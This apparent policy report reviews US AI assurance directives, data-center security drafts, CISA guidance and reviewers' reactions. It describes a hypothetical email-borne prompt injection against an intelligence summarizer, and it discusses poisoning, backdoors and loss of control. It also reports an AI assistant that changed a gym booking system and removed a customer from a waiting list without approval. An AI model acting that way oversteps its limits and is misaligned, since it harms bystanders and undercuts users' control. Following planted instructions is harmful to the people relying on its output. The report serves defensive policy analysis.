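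ODNI still has to address AI assurance because federal law, as reproduced by Congress.wiki, calls for testing standards and benchmarks for the intelligence community's AI. But part of its current directive needs to be replaced. Haines required the community's risk rules to include the restrictions in NSM-25, a Biden memorandum, and its companion framework. According to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, the framework restricted using AI to estimate casualties before a strike without rigorous testing, and issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output without sufficient warnings. In June 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The directive's own rules on registration and audits don't depend on NSM-25, but ODNI has to decide what will replace the rest.

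### The defense act and the presidential memoranda

Congress gave DOD firmer instructions than the plan did. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025, gave the department 180 days to adopt a policy for securing its AI systems against threats including tampering and prompt injection. It also called for security requirements for AI contractors and a team to write a common framework for assessing AI models. For the intelligence agencies, the act requires tracking how AI systems perform, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025).

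The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, replaced NSM-25. It binds agencies and names assurance as one of four "pillars", alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. Agencies must ensure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. They must also prevent any company from acting without the government's approval to disable or materially change a system the military depends on.

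These are two different kinds of assurance. The first requires tests, skilled testers and time, while an agency can get the second with a contract clause. Crowell & Moring expected all four pillars to become contract requirements in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). A clause requiring a model to be "robust" will have little effect until someone specifies how to measure robustness.

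The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), a companion memorandum that Trump signed on June 12, requires national security systems, including classified networks, to meet at least NIST's cybersecurity standards unless a committee of defense, intelligence and budget officials decides otherwise. National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) explained that the requirements also cover contractors that run such systems for the government. The memorandum also gives the NSA director power to issue emergency orders and requires new rules for reporting incidents.

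| Task | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DOD-wide policy on AI security | DOD | June 16, 2026 |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | The committee and the White House budget office | September 3, 2026 |
| Joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance | DOD, ODNI and NSA | October 3, 2026 |
| Standard methods for testing AI | DOD, through NSA, and ODNI | October 3, 2026 |
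| Updated incident policies | Agencies with national security systems | About December 9, 2026, if each earlier step took the full time |
| Common framework for assessing AI models | DOD | June 1, 2027 |

None of the documents due by October appears to be public. The agencies may have finished some of them on time without publishing them, since the White House has to review the strategy and the test methods first, and Trump also ordered a classified annex.

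NSPM-11 does not mention NIST or CAISI, although the White House had named both as partners in the plan's directive on DOD's toolkits. The NSA and ODNI are now in charge of test methods. As head of ODNI, Jay Clayton shares responsibility for writing the assurance strategy. He also became the president's AI czar around the time the strategy was due (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026).

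### One system, from purchase to monitoring

Suppose an intelligence agency within DOD wants a language model to summarize incoming reports, so that analysts can choose which to read in full.

An agency buying a model first needs a contract that stops the vendor from switching it off or altering it without permission. Buyers also have to follow the Pentagon's October guidance on Trump's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" requirements, described in Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). A politically neutral model can still leave a source's doubts out of a summary, so the agency needs its own test of the summaries. ODNI's directive does not apply to testing a product before buying it, as long as the agency doesn't use the product in its operations.

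The agency could have the model summarize old reports and ask analysts to check every important claim. If the model distorts 1% of claims and each report contains ten, an analyst who reads 50 summaries a day will see five distorted claims on average, and the chance of a day without any is less than 1% (0.99^500). The agency then has to decide which errors it can accept, since dropping the word "possibly" from a report about a missile launch is much worse than misspelling a village's name.

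After the purchase, the agency must approve the model for this use, assess its effects on privacy and enter it in the intelligence community's registry. If the agency waives a minimum safety practice, it must report the waiver to the community's chief AI officer within three days.

Testers should then attack the model. A foreign spy service that expects the agency to intercept its emails could hide an instruction in one of them telling the model to leave a certain port out of any summary. Testers need advance approval from the agency's chief AI officer to try this attack.

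Classification is a less obvious problem. If an agency trains a model on top secret reports and the model could reveal them, its summaries are top secret by default, even those of reports that are only secret, so colleagues with lower clearances can't read them. The agency could avoid this by using a model that was never trained on classified reports and keeps nothing from one task to the next.

Once the model is in use, the agency must tell readers that AI wrote the summaries, unless secrecy prevents it. Analysts remain responsible for their conclusions and must be able to reject the model's output.

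The agency must also keep testing for unexpected changes in performance. Suppose staff check 200 summaries a week and typically find about four bad ones. An alarm set at eight bad summaries would go off by mistake in about one week in 20. If the true error rate doubled, the alarm would go off in only about 55% of weeks. Checking more summaries or combining several weeks would help, but analysts would have less time for their main work.

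Agencies have to repeat most of their tests when a developer releases a new version of a model. If a new version comes out every two months and testing takes six weeks, an agency can use the latest version for less than three weeks before the next one is released. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to make frontier models available "without delay", so testers will be under pressure to do less. AI Forge's program now includes research on how to keep justifying trust in a system as it changes, which could eventually make retesting faster.

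### High-security data centers

A model that has passed every test is still vulnerable if a foreign spy can copy or alter it. The White House wanted technical standards for data centers that could resist the most capable state attackers. The main public result is a NIST draft, SP 800-239, published on July 27, 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal alert, says the draft implements the plan's call for standards. This overstates the draft's role, because NIST presents it as groundwork for later guidelines.

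*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) compares AI data centers with supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides a data center into four zones for outside access, management, computing and storage. The access zone is more exposed than a supercomputer's because it handles a constant flow of requests and exchanges data with other systems.

The threats they analyze include the following:

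- Outsiders or employees can steal a model's weights, and AI agents with broad access can act as insiders too.
- In a distillation attack, someone collects a model's answers and uses them to train a cheaper copy.
- Attackers can poison training data or tamper with chips and software before they reach the center.
- Malicious firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine, can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system.
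- Customers who share a chip may find remnants of each other's data in its memory.
- A defective chip can make arithmetic errors that nobody notices, without any attacker.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging requests and answers, checking every user and device continuously, and requiring human approval for critical steps such as putting a new model into service. They also recommend hardware that verifies software before running it, and confidential computing, which protects data during processing, even from the center's operator.

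Most of this is sound advice for any large AI data center, but a standard for defending against the most capable states would need much more. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to other work. A foreign intelligence service could bribe an engineer or intercept a shipment of servers instead of attacking the network.

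The draft also sets no levels of protection that an inspector could check. For example, Guo and Tomlinson mention that some high-security centers can limit how fast data leaves. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 13 minutes. At one megabyte per second, the theft would take more than 11 days, and guards would have a reasonable chance of noticing. The slower rate is still enough to send text to thousands of users, at about four bytes per token. A standard would have to set a limit and specify who could raise it.

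Other groups have worked on parts of this problem. In 2024 the research organization RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, the highest meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* looked for gaps in how existing standards cover single-owner data centers that train frontier models. A classified center would resemble these more than the shared commercial centers that much of NIST's draft covers.

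Even a final version might not bind the military. NIST's guidelines don't apply to national security systems without approval from the officials in charge of those systems. NSPM-12 may provide that approval in advance, but it refers to NIST "standards", and the officials could argue that a guideline is not a standard.

### Has speed displaced assurance?

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) criticized NSPM-11 as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) went further, calling the memorandum's language on constitutional rights "lip service". Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush to adopt AI was leaving Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect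 models from China*.

CIA director John Ratcliffe has defended moving quickly, saying "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). He has a point, since an analyst who has no time to read a warning may miss it, and even an imperfect summary could prevent that. But critics generally want to know how large the risk is before an agency accepts it, and few ask for it to be zero.

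In August 2025, the Pentagon moved its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) from under the deputy secretary to under the under secretary for research and engineering, and some analysts feared this would sideline it. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, replied in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change lets the office "move much more quickly". This may well be true, but the Pentagon's answer mostly concerns delivery, and an office can deliver software faster without testing it any better.

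DOD can draw a stronger argument from its older guidance, which presented responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption because troops hesitate to use systems they don't trust. The White House can also point out that Trump made assurance a pillar of the memorandum and set deadlines for it. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interpreted the June directives as a sign that the administration, which had left AI companies relatively unrestricted, was becoming more cautious.

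"Displaced" is therefore too strong, but the schedule does favor speed. Trump gave agencies the same 120 days to update their procurement for "rapid onboarding" of new models and to submit common test methods for review. An agency that met both deadlines would have been ready to buy models before it had an approved way to test them. GAO also found that DOD and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases, so DOD may learn little from what it buys. If the department published how many AI systems it had rejected or sent back for repairs after testing, outsiders could judge whether the tests still affect its purchases.

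## Secure-by-design guidance for civilian agencies and critical infrastructure

The military and the intelligence agencies have their own assurance policies, but the White House gave civilian agencies, hospitals and utilities little more than the aim that AI in safety-critical and homeland security uses should be secure-by-design and alert people to attacks such as data poisoning. CISA, the NSA and NIST have published several guides relevant to this aim. The finished ones are voluntary for utilities, and NIST has not finished two documents that agencies could use to fit AI into their existing security programs.

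### From software to AI

CISA began promoting secure-by-design for ordinary software in April 2023 to shift the work of security from customers to manufacturers. Manufacturers were shipping products with default passwords and well-known kinds of flaws, leaving schools, hospitals and small utilities to protect themselves. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a CISA pledge to make progress within a year on seven goals, such as getting rid of default passwords, with no penalty for missing them. CyberScoop reported that some praised the campaign for getting industry to agree on shared principles, while others thought it amounted to a "pinky promise".

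In November 2023, CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre applied secure-by-design principles to AI in their *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines cover a system's design, development, deployment and operation. Later guidance addresses data separately, because a model learns behavior from data rather than having all of it programmed.

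An AI system that looks for weapons in X-ray images of airport luggage would need different precautions at each stage:

- In design, the developer decides what the system may do on its own and what happens when it fails. Screeners might search every bag by hand until it works again.
- Before training, the developer checks where the images came from and whether anyone has altered them.
- During development, the developer vets software from other companies and has testers attack the system.
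- At deployment, the airport puts the system on a separate network and limits who can change its settings.
- In operation, staff watch for falling accuracy, which could mean that an attacker has interfered, or just that passengers have started carrying a new kind of laptop.

The guidance repeatedly covers three threats: data poisoning, prompt injection (planted instructions that can hijack an agent) and model theft, which includes imitating a model's behavior as well as copying its weights.

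The White House's request for AI that raises an alarm mostly concerns the last stage. Staff who watch for falling accuracy may notice crude poisoning, but they will miss a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. Checking the data before training is therefore at least as important as monitoring the model afterward.

### The guidance in 2026

| Guidance | Issued by | For whom | Main advice | Status |
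|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data security | NSA, CISA, FBI and three foreign agencies | Federal agencies, defense contractors, infrastructure operators | Know where data came from and protect it | Final, May 2025 |
| AI in operational technology | CISA, an Australian agency and seven partners | Infrastructure owners and operators | Keep people in charge and be able to run without AI | Final, December 2025 |
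| AI agents | Six agencies from five countries | Government, infrastructure and industry | Give agents little access and only low-risk tasks | Final, May 2026 |
| Cyber AI Profile | NIST | Any organization | Manage AI risks within an existing security program | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| Security control overlays | NIST | Organizations that use or develop AI | Adapt standard security controls to AI | Concept paper and one outline |

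No later version of the three joint guides appears to have come out.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) came out two months before the plan. It focuses on three risks: data from unreliable suppliers, poisoned data, and drift, in which the data a system receives gradually stops resembling its training data. According to ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security*, the guidance recommends ten steps, including encrypting data and using digital signatures to detect altered files. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" federal agencies and infrastructure operators to review the advice.

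Operational technology consists of the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and generators. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives owners of these systems four principles: understand AI, decide whether it suits the task, set up rules and testing for it, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. It warns that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. Operators are not required to follow the guidance.

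The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA and the NSA co-wrote, is the most detailed of the three. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic* (2026) describes it as the first joint guidance on AI agents from the "Five Eyes" countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). The six agencies advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. They warn, for example, that an agent told to maximize a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

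In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used the guidance to explain a real case in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not undo the removal. The consequences were trivial, but an agent that found a similar shortcut in a control room could do serious damage.

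NIST's documents are at an earlier stage. Its Cyber AI Profile adapts the Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary set of security goals that many organizations already use. The draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defense and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST planned to follow it with a fuller public draft in 2026, but in mid-November the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still had the status "Reviewing Comments", nine and a half months after the comment period ended. NIST had held three online working sessions in the spring, and in August it published Megas, Patrick and Snyder's *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (2026), which covers an earlier event.

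The overlays could matter more to federal agencies. Agencies must already choose security controls from a large NIST catalog, SP 800-53, and an overlay adapts the catalog to a particular technology. For example, the catalog calls for limits on who can reach sensitive information, and an overlay could explain how to apply them to a model's weights. Three weeks after the plan, NIST published a concept paper proposing five overlays, for language model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. By late October 2026, NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, listed only one further text, a January outline of the predictive AI overlay. An agency that wants to deploy an AI agent has over 100 recommended practices from the Five Eyes agencies, but no NIST overlay to help it fit them into the controls it must already use.

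### An agent in a water utility's control room

Suppose a vendor offers an AI agent to a town's water utility that has 3,000 customers and four operators. The agent would read the sensors, forecast demand, run the pumps when electricity is cheap, and adjust the chlorine.

CISA would have the utility first ask whether it needs AI. A simple timer that fills the tank at night might provide most of the savings. Chlorine dosing is a safety decision, since too little can make people ill and too much is also harmful, so the agencies would keep language models out of it. The utility could let the agent recommend pump schedules and leave the chlorine to its existing controller.

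CISA then advises operators negotiating a contract to find out where the vendor runs the model, what software it contains and whether it works without a constant internet connection. The utility should control how the vendor uses its data, such as pump diagrams, which would help an attacker. It should also be able to turn off the AI features, and the vendor should have to tell the utility if the agent is found to give bad advice.

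The most important safeguard is how the utility connects the agent. The agencies prefer that the control network send sensor readings out and that the agent have no standing connection back in. An attacker who took over the agent could then make it recommend a bad schedule but could not use it to start a pump. An operator would have to read each recommendation and enter the change by hand, which is slower but provides the human approval the agencies want anyway.

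The agent should have its own identity and keys, so that its actions can be told apart from a person's in the logs. It should have access only to the tools it needs and should not be able to edit the logs. The utility should try it on test equipment first, and then let it make recommendations for a while before anyone acts on them.

Once the agent is in use, operators should check its claims against other evidence, such as a second pressure gauge. They also need firm limits that do not depend on the AI. For example, the ordinary controller could reject any schedule that would leave the tank less than 40% full. This would protect the town's supply for firefighting even if an operator approved a bad recommendation. Operators should also practice running the plant without the agent. Otherwise, after two years of good recommendations, they may forget how to plan a schedule themselves.

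The advice is sensible, but there is a lot of it. About 60 of the practices for AI agents are mainly for vendors and operators. A utility with four operators will struggle even to work out which ones apply to it.

### What the safeguards cost

CISA and its partners did not estimate what their advice would cost. Their example of an AI system that predicts generator failures has targets for reducing downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, but no budget for the safeguards. The organizations they thank for contributing are BP, several large technology and security companies, and unnamed Australian infrastructure organizations. With more help from small American utilities, they might have made fewer recommendations.

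The figures below are assumptions for the example, with labor at $50 an hour.

| Safeguard | To set up | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network with a one-way data link | $25,000 | |
| Spare equipment for testing | $10,000 | |
| Legal review of the contract | $5,000 | |
| Logging and monitoring service | | $12,000 |
| Half an hour of operator review a day | | $9,100 |
| Two days of manual practice for each operator | | $3,200 |
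| Total | $40,000 | $24,300 |

If the utility spreads the setup costs over five years, it pays about $32,300 a year, or $11 per customer. If its electricity bill is $60,000 a year and the agent saves 10% of that, the utility would spend $32,300 to save $6,000, even if the agent were free. It would need a bill of about $323,000 to break even, so the same safeguards could make sense for a utility more than five times as large.

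Some of these costs do not belong to the AI project, because a utility should separate its networks and practice manual operation anyway. The agent might also save money on repairs. But on these figures, a small utility that follows the guidance honestly would decide not to buy it. The greater danger is that the utility buys the agent and skips the safeguards, or that a routine upgrade of its control software adds AI features without anyone at the utility making a decision about them.

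### What could make the guidance binding

Several rules already bind federal civilian agencies. In April 2025, the White House budget office gave agencies a year to introduce testing, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in safety-critical functions of infrastructure. The rule covers only agencies' own use of AI. CISA can also issue binding operational directives to civilian agencies. In October 2026, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, urged CISA to issue one on operational technology, according to *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026). Some of the coalition's members sell security products for such systems and would probably benefit from a directive.

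A directive would not bind a town's water utility, but the coalition argued that it would show the market what the government considers good practice. A single small utility also has little power to demand control systems whose AI features it can turn off. If the directive required federal hospitals and laboratories to buy such systems, vendors would have a reason to build that option into the products they sell to everyone.

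Cybersecurity regulation varies widely by sector. Companies that run the main electric grid must meet cybersecurity standards and can face fines of more than $1 million a day, though the standards do not deal specifically with AI agents. The rules for water utilities are much weaker. A 2018 law requires utilities that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their electronic systems, but it does not set a minimum level of security. In 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. It withdrew the instruction that October, after three states and industry groups sued.

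Insurers could require some safeguards before they cover a utility. Many already ask about passwords and backups, and they could easily add a question about whether an AI agent can change pump settings. But insurance gives utilities less reason to improve security when it excludes the most likely serious attack. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies in its market to exclude certain losses from state-backed cyberattacks. A utility that fears foreign hackers may therefore lower its premium by improving security but still not get full coverage.

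Courts could also give the guidance some force. If an AI agent contaminated a town's water, a judge might ask why the utility had ignored CISA's advice to keep language models away from safety decisions. But a lawsuit would come after the harm, and its outcome would be hard to predict.

### Evidence of adoption and effect

None of the agencies has published figures on how many operators follow the AI guidance, or on whether those that do have fewer incidents. The guidance is too new for much evidence to exist. The way operators and agencies have treated older, simpler advice is a better indication of what will happen.

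Water systems have a poor security record. In late 2023, Iran-linked hackers took over a controller at a Pennsylvania water utility, and CISA warned other utilities to change default passwords and disconnect such devices from the internet. In July 2026, attackers targeted more than 100 exposed controllers at American water systems, according to TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. The coalition put the total at hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states. Some utilities had to issue boil-water notices or run equipment by hand. Officials suspected hackers with links to Iran, but the attribution was uncertain. Greig reported that many of the devices should never have been online, had default passwords or none, and were on the same network as unrelated systems.

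These attacks did not depend on flaws in AI systems. After nearly three years of warnings, too few utilities had taken some of the simplest precautions. Some utilities probably did act on the warnings and avoided attack, so the advice may have helped, but nobody has counted them. Utilities that haven't set a password are unlikely to follow more demanding advice, such as giving an AI agent its own cryptographic identity.

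CISA recommends manual operation as the fallback for AI, but this fallback is also weaker than it should be. The IT Nerd (2026) reported in *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* that only 15% of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. A plant that relied on an AI agent could be unable to keep running if the vendor needed a week to repair the agent.

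Federal agencies have had trouble following even mandatory rules, so a rule without enforcement may achieve little more than advice. Greig reported that GAO had found only 7 of 22 civilian agencies fully met the White House's requirement to list their networked operational technology and similar devices. The lists were due in September 2024. An agency that does not know which controllers it owns cannot tell whether an upgrade has added AI to one of them.

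### Voluntary guidance or mandatory requirements?

The main argument for keeping the AI guidance voluntary is that no one knows much about the right safeguards yet. The Five Eyes agencies say that standards and methods for evaluating agents are still immature, and CISA notes that international AI standards mostly concern office computing, not industrial equipment. A rule written in 2024 might not have covered agents at all. If regulators made today's advice compulsory, utilities could spend money on measures that turn out not to work. A voluntary guide is also much easier to correct than a rule.

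Cost is the other serious objection to rules. The United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*, and many are too small to employ a security specialist. If Congress required the safeguards without paying for them, some towns would raise water bills or put off replacing old pipes.

But a utility bears only part of the cost of its poor security. Suppose a safeguard costs $5,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious outage from 3% to 1%. An outage would cost the utility $100,000 and its customers another $1 million. The safeguard is worth $2,000 a year to the utility (0.02 × $100,000) but $22,000 to the town as a whole (0.02 × $1.1 million). A manager who looks only at the utility's budget would reject it. A town that owns its utility should care about both figures, but its voters cannot easily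 see whether the network is secure until something goes wrong.

The summer attacks strengthened this argument politically. On August 10, 2026, two Senate Democrats introduced a bill to set cybersecurity standards for water utilities, a step Republicans and industry have long opposed (Willson, 2026, *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*). The Water Cyber Shield Act would give the EPA more money and tools for cybersecurity assessments, according to TechRadar's *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late*. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) calls for stronger defenses at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones. Small utilities would probably gain more from a visiting engineer than from another guide, but CISA, with its reduced staff, would struggle to send many engineers.

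Congress could combine mandates with voluntary guidance. It could require a few old, well-tested precautions, such as passwords, separate networks and the ability to run a plant by hand, and pay for them at small utilities. It could also prohibit language models from controlling anything that could injure people unless a person approves each action. The rest could stay voluntary until there is evidence about what works.

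Requirements for vendors would be closer to the original idea of secure-by-design. The AI guidance for operational technology puts much of the work back on customers, who have to question vendors, negotiate contracts and test products. If a tenth of the country's water systems bought an agent and spent one hour on each of the 60 practices for vendors and operators, the work would take more than 900,000 hours. A vendor could settle many of those questions once, in the product, by shipping an agent with a working off switch and no write access to the controls.

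## How safety researchers and outside reviewers judged the directives

Most AI safety organizations that commented on the plan in July 2025 liked its safety directives more than they had expected to, and complained mainly about what the White House had left out. A year later, many reviewers worried less about the plan's text than about the administration's other actions, such as using export controls to force Fable 5 off the market.

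### The reception in July 2025

*Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* (Transformer, 2025) reported that observers had feared the plan would not even nominally acknowledge AI's risks. They had reason to fear this, because Trump had ordered the plan in the name of AI dominance and Vice President Vance had scolded the European Union for the kind of safeguards the plan ended up including (Frazier, *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?*, 2025).

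Safety researchers had for years wanted government support for interpretability, which could show whether a model is safe or only looks safe in tests. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Institute for Law and AI, Bullock (2025) expected all three research directives to help secure frontier AI. Anthropic also commended them. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the new priority but had asked for more specific steps. Stephenson and colleagues wanted agencies to favor interpretable AI when buying systems for high-stakes uses, and to sign agreements with companies for research on critical systems.

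The evaluation directives were popular too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* compared them to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. The comparison is too generous, because CAISI, unlike the FDA, cannot keep a product off the market.

Being named in the plan at all was good news for CAISI. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, counted 17 mentions of the center and noted that its survival had been uncertain until about six weeks earlier. They also liked the AI-ISAC, having argued before that the government needed a "nervous system" for AI threats. Bullock favored planning for incidents because it makes the country more resilient without directly burdening developers.

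The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the plan heading by heading in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good* (2025) and judged it "insufficient but helpful". Mowshowitz tried to explain why both people who fear AI and people who scoff at the danger liked it. Those who feared AI looked at the proposed actions, while the others mostly cared about the defiant tone. The two groups also shared an interest in reliability, because nobody can deploy a system they can't rely on. At current levels of spending, more safety research would make AI both safer and more useful.

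This praise should be discounted somewhat because reviewers were comparing the plan with what they had feared. Mowshowitz doubted that this administration would have approved a much better plan. IAPS, Anthropic and the Federation of American Scientists had also sent the White House their own proposals and were pleased to see some of them in the plan. These groups were better able to judge whether the ideas were good than whether agencies would carry them out.

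### What reviewers found missing

Reviewers complained most often about funding. ChinaTalk's *Trump's AI Action Plan* gave the plan the grade "would be real nice if it happens". The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, argued in *America's AI Action Plan: What to Watch* (2025) that the interpretability work lacked the necessary urgency and scale. AEI also complained that about a third of the plan's actions had no lead agency. The share was somewhat smaller among the safety directives, where four of twenty lacked one. Brookings noted that the administration had canceled more than 1,600 active NSF grants while giving NSF a long list of new duties.

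Reviewers also objected that companies could ignore the tests. Transformer wrote that an "evaluations ecosystem" would be useful only if companies evaluated their models, which no law required. Anthropic wanted developers to report publicly on their safety testing under a single national standard. IAPS worried about models that companies use internally before release, and suggested legal protection for employees who report dangers. Mowshowitz asked how the government would get to test models before release and what it would do if it found a problem.

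A third complaint was that the White House had barely addressed loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, told Transformer that the plan was a "missed opportunity" to discuss the danger. In a separate article, AEI criticized the plan for not mentioning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, or superintelligence.

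IAPS researchers connected this silence to the plan's emphasis on beating China. They argued that an AI system outside anyone's control would threaten both countries, so the two governments might need to agree on some limits. For example, the governments could agree to keep models reasoning in ordinary language, which lets people read how a model reached its answer.

Some reviewers also disliked the reason the White House gave for the research. Mowshowitz noted that it presented interpretability and control as ways to get more practical use out of AI, and he thought its idea of "secure" AI covered too few threats. So far, this narrow focus has affected testing more than research. DARPA's agenda for AI Forge includes work on systems that learn goals their operators did not intend, but the classified benchmark for frontier models covers only cyber capabilities.

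### The fear that testing would become regulation

In July 2025, few people who favored light regulation objected to the safety directives. Transformer noted that both AI safety groups and the investor Marc Andreessen could support the plan. The objections came later, when the White House tried to formalize testing.

In May 2026, Trump canceled the signing of an order on voluntary testing about three hours before the ceremony. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, who helped write the plan, had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly relayed an industry worry that voluntary reviews would become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Trump signed the order in June, after officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

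The worry has some logic, because a testing program gives the government a definition of which models matter, a way to get access to them and officials whose job is to review them. A later administration would only have to make participation compulsory. The Cato Institute (2026) thought the Fable 5 affair confirmed the worry, since the White House had promised a voluntary process and then used export controls. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that usually disagrees with Cato about regulation, also concluded that the framework was voluntary "in name only".

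The affair is weaker evidence for Sacks's worry than it first appears. The Commerce Department acted under an existing export law in response to Amazon's report, not a CAISI test, so it could have done the same if the plan had never mentioned testing. If anything, a good test with published criteria would have made it harder for officials to justify pulling the model over flaws that cheaper models could also find.

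Others consider government safety rules unnecessary. KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found investors and founders at a San Francisco technology event delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. Companies have a commercial reason to fix a model that fails their customers, but less reason to prevent harm to other people, such as the owners of the computers that AI agents broke into that summer.

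### Does testing help if nobody has to act on the results?

The reviewers who welcomed the directives and those who dismissed them mostly agreed that the research was worth doing. They disagreed about whether research and testing reduce risk when the government has no power to act on what it learns. The argument that they do not has three premises:

1. A test reduces risk only if somebody does something differently because of the result.
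2. That somebody is usually the developer, who will be reluctant to act if the remedy is expensive.
3. The plan gave the government no way to make the developer act.

Voluntary testing will therefore fix small problems but not the largest ones. It could do harm if a company advertised that the government had tested its model and the public mistook the test for approval. Mowshowitz was also concerned that developers can use good evaluations to make their models more capable.

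The best reply is that developers often act without being forced, and that others can act too. Within one business day, OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. A bank can choose another model, a software company can repair the flaws a model can exploit, and Congress can write a better law if it knows the danger. Research may also have to come first, because a law could hardly require developers to prove why a model behaves as it does while nobody has a reliable method for doing so.

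Each side is partly right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 20 new models have a serious flaw, and testers find it in 12 of them. If developers fix half of those models, 14 flawed ones reach the public instead of 20. A power to require repairs would reduce that number to 8. Better tests that found the flaw in 18 models would reduce it to 11 without that power, and to 2 with it.

But developers will fix nearly all the flaws that take a day to repair and far fewer of those that would delay a release by six months while a competitor catches up. If the most dangerous flaws also take the longest to fix, as seems likely for a model that has learned the wrong goals, voluntary testing will be least effective against them.

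The reply also depends on other people seeing the results. A bank can't use an unpublished CAISI report to avoid a weak model, so the halt on publishing assessments of American models undermined the strongest argument for voluntary testing.

Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, proposes a compromise in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). CAISI would publish one set of evaluations alongside the classified ones, and agencies would require evidence from them when buying AI. A company that refused would lose government sales but could still sell to everyone else. NIST has used a similar arrangement for encryption products since 1995.

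Taylor also thinks evaluators should work inside the companies and test models earlier. The government mostly tests AI models when they are nearly finished, whereas chipmakers measure a wafer at every step of production, so they learn which step went wrong while they can still correct it. Taylor's team wanted evaluators inside the companies in 2023 but had neither the money nor the access. Earlier testing would help especially with expensive flaws, since a developer loses less by changing course halfway through training than just before a launch.

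Testing is also becoming more expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that EquiStamp, a testing company, had been asked to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark around unpublished software flaws. Such flaws can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. A benchmark with 20 of them could cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10% to 20% of CAISI's annual budget.

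### The Wilson Center's audit

The Wilson Center carried out the most systematic review of the plan's first year. It counted 103 recommendations in the plan and checked the public record on each one up to August 27, 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partially implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

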